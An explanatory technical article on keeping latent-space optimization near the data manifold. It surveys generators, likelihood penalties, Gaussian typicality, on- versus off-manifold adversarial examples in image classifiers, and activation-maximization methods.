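# Keeping latent-space optimization on the data manifold

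## What it means for a search to leave the data manifold

Latent-space optimization is a method for finding data with a chosen property, such as an image that strongly activates one neuron of a neural network or a traffic scene in which a driving program crashes the car. A computer scores a candidate, alters it slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times. Engineers use the method to design molecules and other objects, and researchers use it to look for weaknesses in AI systems. The usual problem is that the best-scoring candidate is something that could never occur, such as a picture of coloured static or a molecule that no chemist could make.

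An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours is a list of 196,608 numbers, and therefore a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. Almost every point in that space is static, so drawing pixel values at random would in practice never produce a photograph. But a small change in a photograph's lighting or angle produces another photograph. The manifold hypothesis describes both facts geometrically. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) formulates it as the idea that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The data manifold is the small part of the space on or near which real data lie. Points elsewhere are off-manifold, and the models involved had little or no training data there.

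The evidence for the hypothesis is good, at least for images. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite several estimates of the true number of dimensions of common image datasets, all orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports a cruder measurement. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. The exact hypothesis is still an idealization, since real data may cluster around a surface without lying exactly on it, and the number of dimensions may vary from place to place. For testing an AI system, a more practical notion is the valid input, one that a competent person recognizes as belonging to the system's domain and can label.

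### Generators and latent codes

A generator is a model that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into data such as an image or a molecule. The latent space is the space of all possible codes, though researchers also use the term for the space of a network's internal activations. Codes normally come from a fixed distribution, the prior. This is nearly always a standard Gaussian, where each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

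A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks trained together. The encoder takes a datum and outputs a Gaussian distribution over latent space, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. The decoder, which is the generator, takes a point, or code, drawn from that distribution and outputs a reconstruction of the datum. The training objective rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the distance between each encoder distribution and the Gaussian prior. The penalty spreads the codes of the training data roughly over the region where the prior has its mass, so that after training a user can decode codes drawn from the prior without using the encoder. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that in an autoencoder without a prior, the decoder gets no training on codes that the encoder never outputs. Such codes can decode to points off the manifold even if the autoencoder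 reconstructs every real datum perfectly. VAEs have a milder form of this defect. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* that VAE latent spaces can contain regions supported by little data.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator maps codes drawn from a Gaussian prior to data. A classifier is trained to tell generated data from real data, while the generator is trained to increase the classifier's errors. After training, users keep only the generator. Because training uses only codes drawn from the prior, it does not constrain what the generator produces from a very unusual code. A GAN also gives no usable probability for a finished image, so penalizing improbable images requires a second model.

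A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, its designers mix a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √(1 − σ_t²) · x₀ + σ_t · ε,

and let σ_t rise from near 0 to near 1, at which point almost nothing of the image remains. For every noise level a network learns the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Generation runs the other way: it starts from pure noise and follows these directions, step by step, down to a clean image. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, so that one start can lead to many images. Deterministic samplers, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), add none, and then the starting noise completely specifies the image, as Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, explain. The whole chain of denoising steps is in that case a single function from starting noise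 to image. The starting noise is a latent code like any other, except that it usually has as many coordinates as the data.

With a generator g in hand, the search can move from data to codes. The objective f is the score that the search maximizes, such as a neuron's activation or a car's closeness to a collision. A direct search looks for the datum x with the largest f(x). A latent search, in the notation of Willis and colleagues, looks for

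z* = arg max f(g(z)),

the code whose output scores highest.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every data point lies on the line y = 0 in a plane, with x between −1 and 1, and a linear model trained on this data ends up with the score x + 5y. Since y is zero in every example, the 5 never affects a prediction on the data. Gradient descent never changes it either, because it adjusts the weight on y in proportion to y. The 5 is still the random value the weight had when training began.

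Suppose an optimizer starts at the origin and follows the gradient of the score, which is (1, 5). One step with step size 0.1 takes it to (0.1, 0.5), where the score is 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.6. Of this gain, 2.5 comes from y, the direction that the data never constrained, and only 0.1 from x. The optimizer has worked as designed, but the search has left the manifold in one step. This happens because gradient ascent moves furthest where the slope is steepest, and nothing has kept the slope small in a direction without data.

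Larger networks can behave in the same way. Melamed and colleagues studied networks with two layers, of which only the first learns, trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training update to a neuron's weights is a combination of the training inputs, so it lies in the subspace too, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random initial value for good. They proved that the gradient perpendicular to the data then has, with high probability, a length of at least

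√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the m neurons are active and ℓ of the d input dimensions point away from the data. If both fractions are one half, the bound is about 0.35 however large the network is. That is enough to matter, because a typical input has a length of around √d while the network's output on the hardest training points grows far more slowly with d. Under somewhat stronger conditions they also proved that a shift small relative to the input, and perpendicular to all the data, flips the network's answer, and that the same shift works for many inputs.

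Two remedies follow from the mechanism. Smaller initial weights reduce the part of the weights left over from initialization, and a penalty on the squared weights shrinks that part during training, since no example counteracts the penalty. In the toy case, the penalty would shrink the 5 towards zero. The theorem does not cover curved manifolds, though the experiments suggest that both remedies also help in deeper networks. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) traces the idea back to Tanay and Griffin, who worked out the linear case in 2016 for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change a classifier's answer.

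Searching over codes only partly fixes the toy example. With the perfect generator g(z) = (z, 0), the score of a code is z, so a step of 0.1 gains 0.1. But nothing stops z from growing. After a thousand steps the output is (100, 0), which is on the line but a hundred times further out than any data point. Real generators are also slightly wrong. If the learned one is g(z) = (z, 0.01z³), its error is only 0.01 at z = 1, but at z = 10 the output is 10 units off the line and scores 10 + 5 × 10 = 60. This error raises the score, so a search that maximizes the score moves toward it. Latent search therefore needs its own limits to keep the code where codes normally fall.

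### Four ways of confining the search

Clipping forces pixels or latent coordinates back inside fixed limits after each step. Projection, a closely related method, moves the candidate to the nearest point of a permitted set. In the toy example, projection would reset y to 0 after every step. *CSMapping* (2025), which builds road maps from crowdsourced data, uses projected gradients to keep its latent codes consistent with a Gaussian.

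A prior over latent codes keeps the optimized code similar to a typical sample from that prior. This assumes that the generator is reliable for typical samples.

At each step, diffusion guidance adds the gradient of the objective to the diffusion model's denoising direction, so the image becomes cleaner and higher-scoring at the same time.

A likelihood penalty lowers the objective of any candidate that is improbable under a model p of the data. The search then maximizes

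f(x) + λ log p(x),

where λ sets the price of improbability.

The choice of λ decides what the search can find. Take an ordinary input with f = 1 and log p = −100, and a rare but real failure with f = 5 and log p = −120. Their totals are 1 − 100λ and 5 − 120λ. The failure comes out ahead only if 4 is larger than 20λ, that is, if λ is below 0.2. Above that value the search passes over a failure that exists. A very small λ has the opposite cost, which becomes visible once a patch of static enters the comparison, with f = 9 and log p = −400:

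| Candidate | f | log p | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 1 | −100 | 0 | −9 | −29 |
| Rare failure | 5 | −120 | 3.8 | −7 | −31 |
| Static | 9 | −400 | 5 | −31 | −111 |

Only the middle setting returns the failure. Nobody knows these numbers before the search, so people tune λ by looking at the results.

The same trade-off governs the training of image generators on learned rewards. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, examine methods that adjust a generator's weights to raise a reward, minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The ideal result of such training draws x with probability proportional to

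p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where R is the reward and p_ref the reference model's distribution. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives R(x) + β log p_ref(x), which is the penalized objective with λ = β. For the two candidates above, the failure starts out e²⁰ times less probable than the ordinary input, a factor of about 485 million, and the reward multiplies its odds by e^(4/λ). The two effects cancel at λ = 0.2.

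According to He and colleagues, some penalty is necessary because learned rewards are accurate only near their training data. When the reward was the legibility of text in an image, an existing training method produced readable words in noisy, blurred images. On a toy problem with several clusters of high reward, a strong penalty stopped the reward from rising, and a weak one made the output collapse onto too few clusters. Their solution penalizes only about a tenth of the samples, those that the reward in use ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Their objection to a single fixed λ is reasonable, because a uniform penalty also falls on unusual candidates whose scores are accurate.

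### Why high density is a poor guide

The likelihood penalty assumes that realistic data lie where log p is high, which is wrong in high dimensions. The Gaussian prior shows why.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, starts from a Gaussian vector with 16,384 coordinates. The vector's squared length is the sum of 16,384 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum averages 16,384 with a standard deviation of about 181, so the length is about 128, give or take 0.7. Yet the Gaussian's density, which is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), is highest at zero, where no sampled vector ever falls. The density there is e^8,192 times as high as at a typical sampled vector.

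The explanation is volume. A thin shell at distance r from the origin has a volume proportional to r^16,383. Moving inwards from 128 to 64 multiplies the density by e^6,144, but it shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^16,383, or about e^11,356. Draws of length 64 are therefore rarer than draws of length 128 by a factor of roughly e^5,212. Nearly all the probability sits in a thin shell at distance √d from the centre, where d is the number of coordinates. That shell is the typical region of the Gaussian. More generally, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use a definition from information theory: a point is typical if its −log p lies within a small margin of the average −log p over all draws. For a standard Gaussian the condition becomes

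½ |d − ‖z‖²| ≤ margin,

which excludes vectors that are too short as well as vectors that are too long.

Image generators are sensitive to the length of the starting vector. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) varied this length while keeping the direction fixed, and Stable Diffusion's pictures got worse as the length rose above or fell below 128. A likelihood penalty on the code, λ log p(z), does harm because its gradient, −λz, points straight at the origin. Samuel and colleagues instead use the density of the length r. This density peaks close to 128, and its logarithm in d dimensions is (d − 1) log r − r²/2 plus a constant. *Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026), a method for making small synthetic training sets, penalizes the gap between the length and √d.

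A vector can have the right length and still look nothing like noise. For example, a vector whose 16,384 coordinates all equal 1 has length exactly 128. Bodin and colleagues fed constant vectors of the most likely length to two image models, and generation failed in both, whereas random draws rescaled to the same length gave realistic pictures. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in missing parts of three-dimensional objects, therefore penalizes departures from noise in the mean, spread, skewness and kurtosis of the coordinates. Without that penalty, the filled-in part became more distorted the longer the optimization ran. The constant vector above would be penalized because it has mean 1 and no spread. Formal statistical tests of the noise go further.

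The mismatch between density and realism is just as large for images themselves. Nalisnick and colleagues report that Glow, when trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, assigns higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training data, yet never generates a house number. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the densest images. Their sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then omits the random part of each step. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than its output at any noise level they tried. Depending on that level, the dense images were blank, cartoon-like or blurred, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a test photograph always raised its likelihood. Across 1,344 images with various amounts of blur, the likelihood estimate had a 97% correlation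 with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size.

This changes the worked trade-off if the candidates include a blank grey image with f = 0 and log p = −20. At λ = 0.1 the blank image's total is −2, ahead of the rare failure's −7. The failure now ranks first only if λ is between about 0.014 and 0.05. Below that range the static ranks first, and above it the blank image does, whereas the upper limit was previously 0.2. A search with a strong penalty therefore drifts towards blank images.

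Aiming for typical values of log p instead of high ones would avoid that drift, but it is harder than the Gaussian case suggests. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that the typical set is hard to define for general distributions in a way that keeps the concentration seen in the Gaussian. One possible workaround is to map data back to a latent space with a simple prior and check typicality there. The densities themselves are also fragile. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that if data lie on a thin manifold, then as full-dimensional models converge to the data distribution, their densities must grow without limit near the manifold and come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere else. This makes the density of an accurate model hard to use as a penalty term.

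### Failures and search artifacts

The point (0.1, 0.5) in the toy example has a high score, but that score gives no information about any datum on the line. The point is a search artifact, a high-scoring result that exists only because the search left the region where the models involved are reliable. The unreliable model may be the one that computes the score, or it may be the generator. For example, if a user requests a dog and the generator draws a cat, a classifier that labels the image "cat" is right, but a program that compares the label with the request will record an error.

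A genuine failure is a wrong response to a valid input. The literature on adversarial examples makes a similar distinction. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* reports the view of Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on the kind of data the classifier is meant to handle.

An off-manifold result can still deserve attention. Melamed and colleagues regard label-changing shifts perpendicular to the manifold as especially undesirable, because they bring the input no closer to any other class. Such a shift is a security flaw in a system where an attacker can submit arbitrary pixels. It is almost useless to someone who wants to know how a car will behave on ordinary roads, where no camera will ever record those pixels. The importance of the result therefore depends on which inputs can reach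 the system, which the search score does not measure. Someone has to examine the input that the search returned, decide whether it is valid and what the correct response would have been, and then judge whether it shows a failure of the system or an artifact of the search.

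## Classifiers tested on data whose manifold is known exactly

A formula or a short program generates every example in a synthetic dataset, so a computer can check whether a search result is still on the manifold and what its correct label is, and nobody has to judge validity by eye. Three studies have used such data to test whether a classifier's errors disappear when the search has to stay on the manifold.

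### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used the simplest data, now known as the adversarial spheres. Every data point lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin of a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which. The manifold consists of exactly these two surfaces. A point's distance from the origin determines its label, and the gap between the spheres rules out borderline cases.

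Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It then classified 20 million new points without a mistake, so its error rate is probably below about one in ten million. They searched for errors with an attack that starts from a correctly classified point and takes up to 1,000 gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss. After each step, the attack rescales the point to its original length, which keeps it on its own sphere and so preserves its true label.

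The attack still succeeded. From random points on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These are real failures, and a likelihood penalty could not have filtered them out, because the data density is the same everywhere on the sphere.

On a high-dimensional sphere, errors can be rare and still lie close to almost every point. In three dimensions, a polar cap that covers 1% of the unit sphere begins at height 0.98, far from most of the surface. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly the whole surface is close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of this sphere begins at height 0.10, which is close to almost every point.

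Among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the one that lies furthest from a random point on average. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to show that for any classifier the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, some 6,000 times lower. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit. The networks' errors were about as far from ordinary points as the geometry allows.

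A simpler network shows where such errors come from. Its score for a point is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and it assigns the point to the outer sphere if the score exceeds 1. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million examples, at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. A search can shift the length of an inner point towards coordinates whose coefficients exceed 1, until the total exceeds 1 as well. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution.

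The limit on distance applies to spheres and may not carry over to images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, that average was 1.3. Image classifiers could therefore become more robust without making fewer ordinary mistakes. The number of dimensions also matters, since the attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

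### Letters with known transformations

With images, a search that stays on the manifold can change the correct answer, for example by turning a handwritten 5 into a 6. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, wrote a definition that excludes such cases. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is an altered version x̃ that the classifier f gets wrong although y is still the most probable label:

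f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The definition uses probabilities under the true data distribution, so checking it exactly requires knowing how the data are generated. Stutz and colleagues therefore built a dataset called FONTS. A program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it to make a 28-by-28-pixel image. Because the program is differentiable, a gradient search can adjust the transformation directly while keeping the letter the same. For EMNIST, a set of real handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold with a separate generator for each class, using a model that combines a VAE and a GAN. The search clipped each of the ten latent coordinates to between −2 and 2.

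They also ran ordinary attacks on the pixels and measured how far the results were from the manifold. On FONTS, they looked for the closest image that the program can produce with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about as large as the alteration. The attack had therefore left the manifold almost at a right angle. On EMNIST, they measured the distance to a flat subspace through the image's 50 nearest neighbours and found the same pattern. Melamed and colleagues' theorem predicts such perpendicular shifts for data in a flat subspace.

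Latent attacks were harder to carry out, but they also succeeded, and they changed images in visibly meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 on EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization. The evidence is strong on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the generated images were less like the classifier's real mistakes.

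The two kinds of error also responded differently to adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Training on latent attacks raised ordinary test accuracy, especially when there were few training images. On Fashion-MNIST, this benefit largely disappeared with the learned generator but returned when the attack used simple shifts and rotations. Training on pixel attacks made the classifier more robust to them, but the classifier needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach normal accuracy. According to Stutz and colleagues, this is because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as its actual task. Combining both kinds of training recovered accuracy but lost some robustness to pixel attacks.

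### Curves that cross themselves

The spheres and the FONTS letters are both unrealistic in that no path along the manifold leads from one class to another. Real classes often meet, as handwritten 1s and 7s do. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that separate classes also make it impossible to measure how hard an example is. Their dataset, Squiggles, consists of 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent code into a curve and recomputes the true label after every change to the code. They measure an image's difficulty by the distance in latent space to the nearest code they can find with the other label, with shorter distances meaning harder images. A curve with a tiny crossing near its end counts as hard, and one with a big loop as easy.

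Kindermans and Staats trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66 million drawings, reaching 98.75% accuracy. Its mistakes without an attack were mostly on hard images, with 53% within the smallest distance measured from the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. The strongest latent attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8%, and the resulting errors were again closer to the true boundary than typical images. Larger changes to the latent code lowered accuracy less because they often made the curve easier to classify. A barely visible pixel attack lowered accuracy to 12.86% and worked on easy images as well as hard ones.

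Kindermans and Staats then trained the classifier on drawings with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The noise widens the region that contains training data, so a slightly altered drawing no longer falls outside it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack was now 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on drawings near the true boundary, where ordinary mistakes occur. They call these errors excusable because people also find the drawings hard. However, when they split the attacks into a part along the manifold and a part away from it, the second part still accounted for most of the strength.

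This remedy becomes harder to apply as images grow. At 120 by 120 pixels, a latent attack reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. A pixel attack with the same strength per pixel as before reduced accuracy to 88.52% even after training with noise. The volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, and Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

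### Why the spheres had so many more errors

On the spheres, almost every point has an error on the manifold nearby. On Squiggles, the strongest latent attack only raises the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%. Much of this difference probably comes from the manifold's dimension. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so an attack can combine hundreds of tiny moves without leaving it. A FONTS letter has only six transformation parameters. A Squiggles code has 1,200 numbers, but they describe a sum of smooth waves over a short interval, so the curves vary in far fewer than 1,200 ways. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 45 dimensions, depending on the dataset and the method, so in this respect they resemble the curves more than the spheres.

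In all three studies, errors on the manifold behave like ordinary generalization errors. More training data made them rarer on FONTS and eliminated them from the simple network on the spheres. On Squiggles they clustered where the task is hard. An unconstrained search for the smallest harmful change will usually leave the manifold even if there are errors on it, because off-manifold errors are closer to the starting point. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using a flat local approximation of the manifold, and found that attacks confined to directions away from the manifold needed much smaller changes than attacks confined to directions along it.

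### Natural images and larger models

Synthetic data cannot show what share of a real classifier's errors lie on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and every label was correct. One ImageNet photograph shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, so no single label is right. A classifier trained on ImageNet may well have many more errors on the manifold than 5%.

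Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that it does. They attacked ResNet-50, a larger classifier, on ImageNet through both the pixels and the latent space of a generator. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
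| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection from the other, which supports the distinction Stutz and colleagues drew. Training on latent attacks also raised ordinary accuracy, as it had on FONTS, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 91.80% to 78.93%.

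The 0.26% figure is weak evidence that nearly every photograph has a genuine error close to it on the manifold. Xiao and colleagues limited the change to the latent code but not the change to the image, and they acknowledge that the resulting images are not close to the originals. Their generator only approximates the manifold, and they could not recompute the true label, so some of these errors may be artifacts of the search.

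A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, did limit the change to the image. Attacks restricted to the 500 directions in which the training images vary most reduced accuracy to 12%, while attacks restricted to the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%. This suggests that the high-variance directions matter a great deal. But a flat 500-dimensional subspace also contains a vast number of points that are not photographs of anything, so it only loosely approximates the manifold.

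Three studies from 2026 examine the space around natural images without a generator. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) copied the same images at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For a classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of seed photographs fell about tenfold. The pictures' content hardly changes between resolutions, while the number of pixels grows 39-fold, so most of the added directions presumably lead off the manifold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design makes the attacks easier. They also found that real image classes occupy far smaller volumes than general theorems about unavoidable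 adversarial examples assume, so those theorems' bounds are uninformative for such images.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest changes to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images that would change the network's label, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. For a normally trained network, the changes were still hard to see after 50 directions, and the decision boundary was also close in most directions between those 50. The errors therefore fill large continuous regions rather than isolated pockets. If photographs of one class vary in about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate for CIFAR-10, at most about 20 of the 50 directions can run along the manifold.

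Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and raised a classifier's confidence in one class until it passed a threshold, usually 90%. Their only constraint was clipping the pixel values. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the figure was over 130,000 of 150,528, and CLIP gave a similar result even when the text to be matched was gibberish. The images looked like static. Because the search starts from static, these figures mainly show that almost any static image has a confidently classified image close by. Clipping does not prevent a search from ending at such an image. Networks that were more robust to pixel attacks had lower figures, and the most robust ones produced a few recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

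None of the 2026 studies separates a large model's on-manifold errors from its off-manifold errors. Doing this for natural images would require a generator accurate enough to use in place of the true manifold.

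## Images that excite a chosen neuron, and limits on pixels and codes

One way to find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. But if the top photographs all show lawn mowers on grass, the neuron may be responding to the mower, the grass or both. Activation maximization replaces the photographs with a search. A program starts from random pixels and changes them step by step in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the task as

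x* = arg max [Φ(x) − R(x)],

where Φ(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. The method also works for output neurons, each of which scores one class. For these, *Feature Visualization* (2017), whose method later became standard, recommends maximizing the raw score and not the probability. The easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the scores of the others.

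### Why unconstrained pixels turn into static

Without the penalty R, the search returns fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how confidently classifiers can label meaningless images. They used an evolutionary search that mutates images at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones. On a classifier of handwritten digits, images that look like static reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%.

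A second version of the search built its images from simple formulas that favour symmetry and repetition. The median confidence on ImageNet rose to 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on white, but was not recognizable as a baseball without the label. Restricting the search to more orderly images made it more successful, but did not make the images realistic. Retraining the digit classifier to put such images in a separate class helped only briefly, because evolution found new ones for each retrained network.

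Part of the explanation is the same as in the toy example, where the data never constrained the score's slope away from the line. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they were trained on. *Feature Visualization* also identifies a cause in the network's design, in which many layers slide a filter across the image several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest fall under one. The gradient is therefore systematically larger on alternate pixels, and following it produces a checkerboard pattern.

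### Limits on pixels

Pixel clipping forces each colour value back into the range an image file can store. This removes values too bright or too dark to store but leaves static, whose values are already within that range. *Natural Pre-Images* also mentions a different kind of clipping, from Yosinski and colleagues, which sets pixels to zero if their values are small or if they barely affect the activation.

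A norm penalty lowers the score of images with large pixel values, which reduces extreme contrast, but it doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. The rows 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same norm, although the first has a single edge and the second alternates like a checkerboard. A total variation penalty, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 1 for the first row and 3 for the second.

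Blurring the image after each step also suppresses fine patterns. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is equivalent to penalizing the squared amplitude of each spatial frequency, with a heavier penalty on higher frequencies. Real edges contain high frequencies too, so blurring weakens them along with the noise. Some methods blur the gradient instead, but this only slows the growth of fine patterns because the highest-scoring image stays the same.

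Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each optimization step. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the filter grid gains activation at one shift and loses it at the next, while a larger shape still excites the neuron after a small shift. Google's "inceptionism" project introduced jitter, and *Natural Pre-Images* reports that it gives sharper and more vivid images.

These methods make many images recognizable but still far from photographic. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* lists unnatural colours and repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, as flaws. The fragments appear because following the gradient for "ostrich" both improves an existing ostrich and starts others elsewhere. One neuron may also respond to several kinds of image. The "bell pepper" neuron responds to both red and green peppers, and a single search tends to mix them. The paper's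 solution was to sort the training photographs of a class into clusters and start each search from the average of 15 photographs in one cluster.

The resulting images of a "grocery store" included rows of fruit, which the classifier sometimes labelled "fig" or "custard apple" with more confidence than "grocery store". Real photographs in that class also show rows of fruit. An unconstrained search would almost certainly have made "grocery store" the top label, so the limits lowered the score somewhat but kept the images closer to the data.

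### Searching over a generator's codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these handmade penalties with a generator. They took an existing network G that turns the activations of one layer of a classifier, CaffeNet, back into images. Its training had rewarded three things: closeness to the original photograph, closeness of the two images' internal features and, as in a GAN, success in passing for a real photograph. The search keeps G fixed and changes only its input code y:

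ŷ = arg max [Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

This generator has no prior, so there is no guarantee of what its decoder will produce from codes its encoder never outputs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured the range of each code coordinate on real validation images and clipped the coordinate to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation they measured. The lower limit is 0 because activations in that layer cannot be negative. They call this a primitive prior and report that it improved the images substantially. They chose the remaining settings by looking at the resulting images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognizable it was.

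Codes from a fully connected layer, where each number depends on the whole picture, gave single coherent objects. Codes from convolutional layers, where each number describes a small patch, again gave repeated fragments, probably because the search has to coordinate hundreds of separate patches without any information about the overall layout.

A realistic image may reflect the generator more than the neuron. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 with ordinary photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. For one classifier they cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. They kept the same generator, which had never been trained on altered images. Images optimized for the altered-class neurons still showed cut-up objects,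 wrong colours or washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes looked mostly normal.

This is good evidence that the generator does not simply overwrite what the neuron has learned. But it covers only large changes shared by a thousand classes, and is weaker evidence about details. The lawn mower comes from the same paper, which argues that grass in an optimized image is evidence that the neuron responds to grass. That argument is weaker when a generator makes the image, because the generator also learned from photographs of mowers on grass and may add the grass itself. Painting over the grass and measuring the activation again would be a better test. Image quality also fell when the classifier was GoogLeNet or ResNet, whose designs differ from CaffeNet's. Later work makes neuron images with diffusion models, where it is also hard to separate the neuron's contribution from the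 generator's.

### Three limits on a code

Most generators have a Gaussian prior, and a search can keep its code near that prior in several ways. The simplest is to clip each coordinate, which works acceptably in a small latent space. Stutz and colleagues clipped ten coordinates to ±2, which allows a code to be as long as 2 × √10, or about 6.3. That is between four and five standard deviations above the typical length.

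In a large latent space, clipping is far too loose. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 coordinates and a typical length of 128. If every coordinate is 3, the code satisfies a limit of ±3, and its length is

√(16,384 × 3²) = 128 × 3 = 384.

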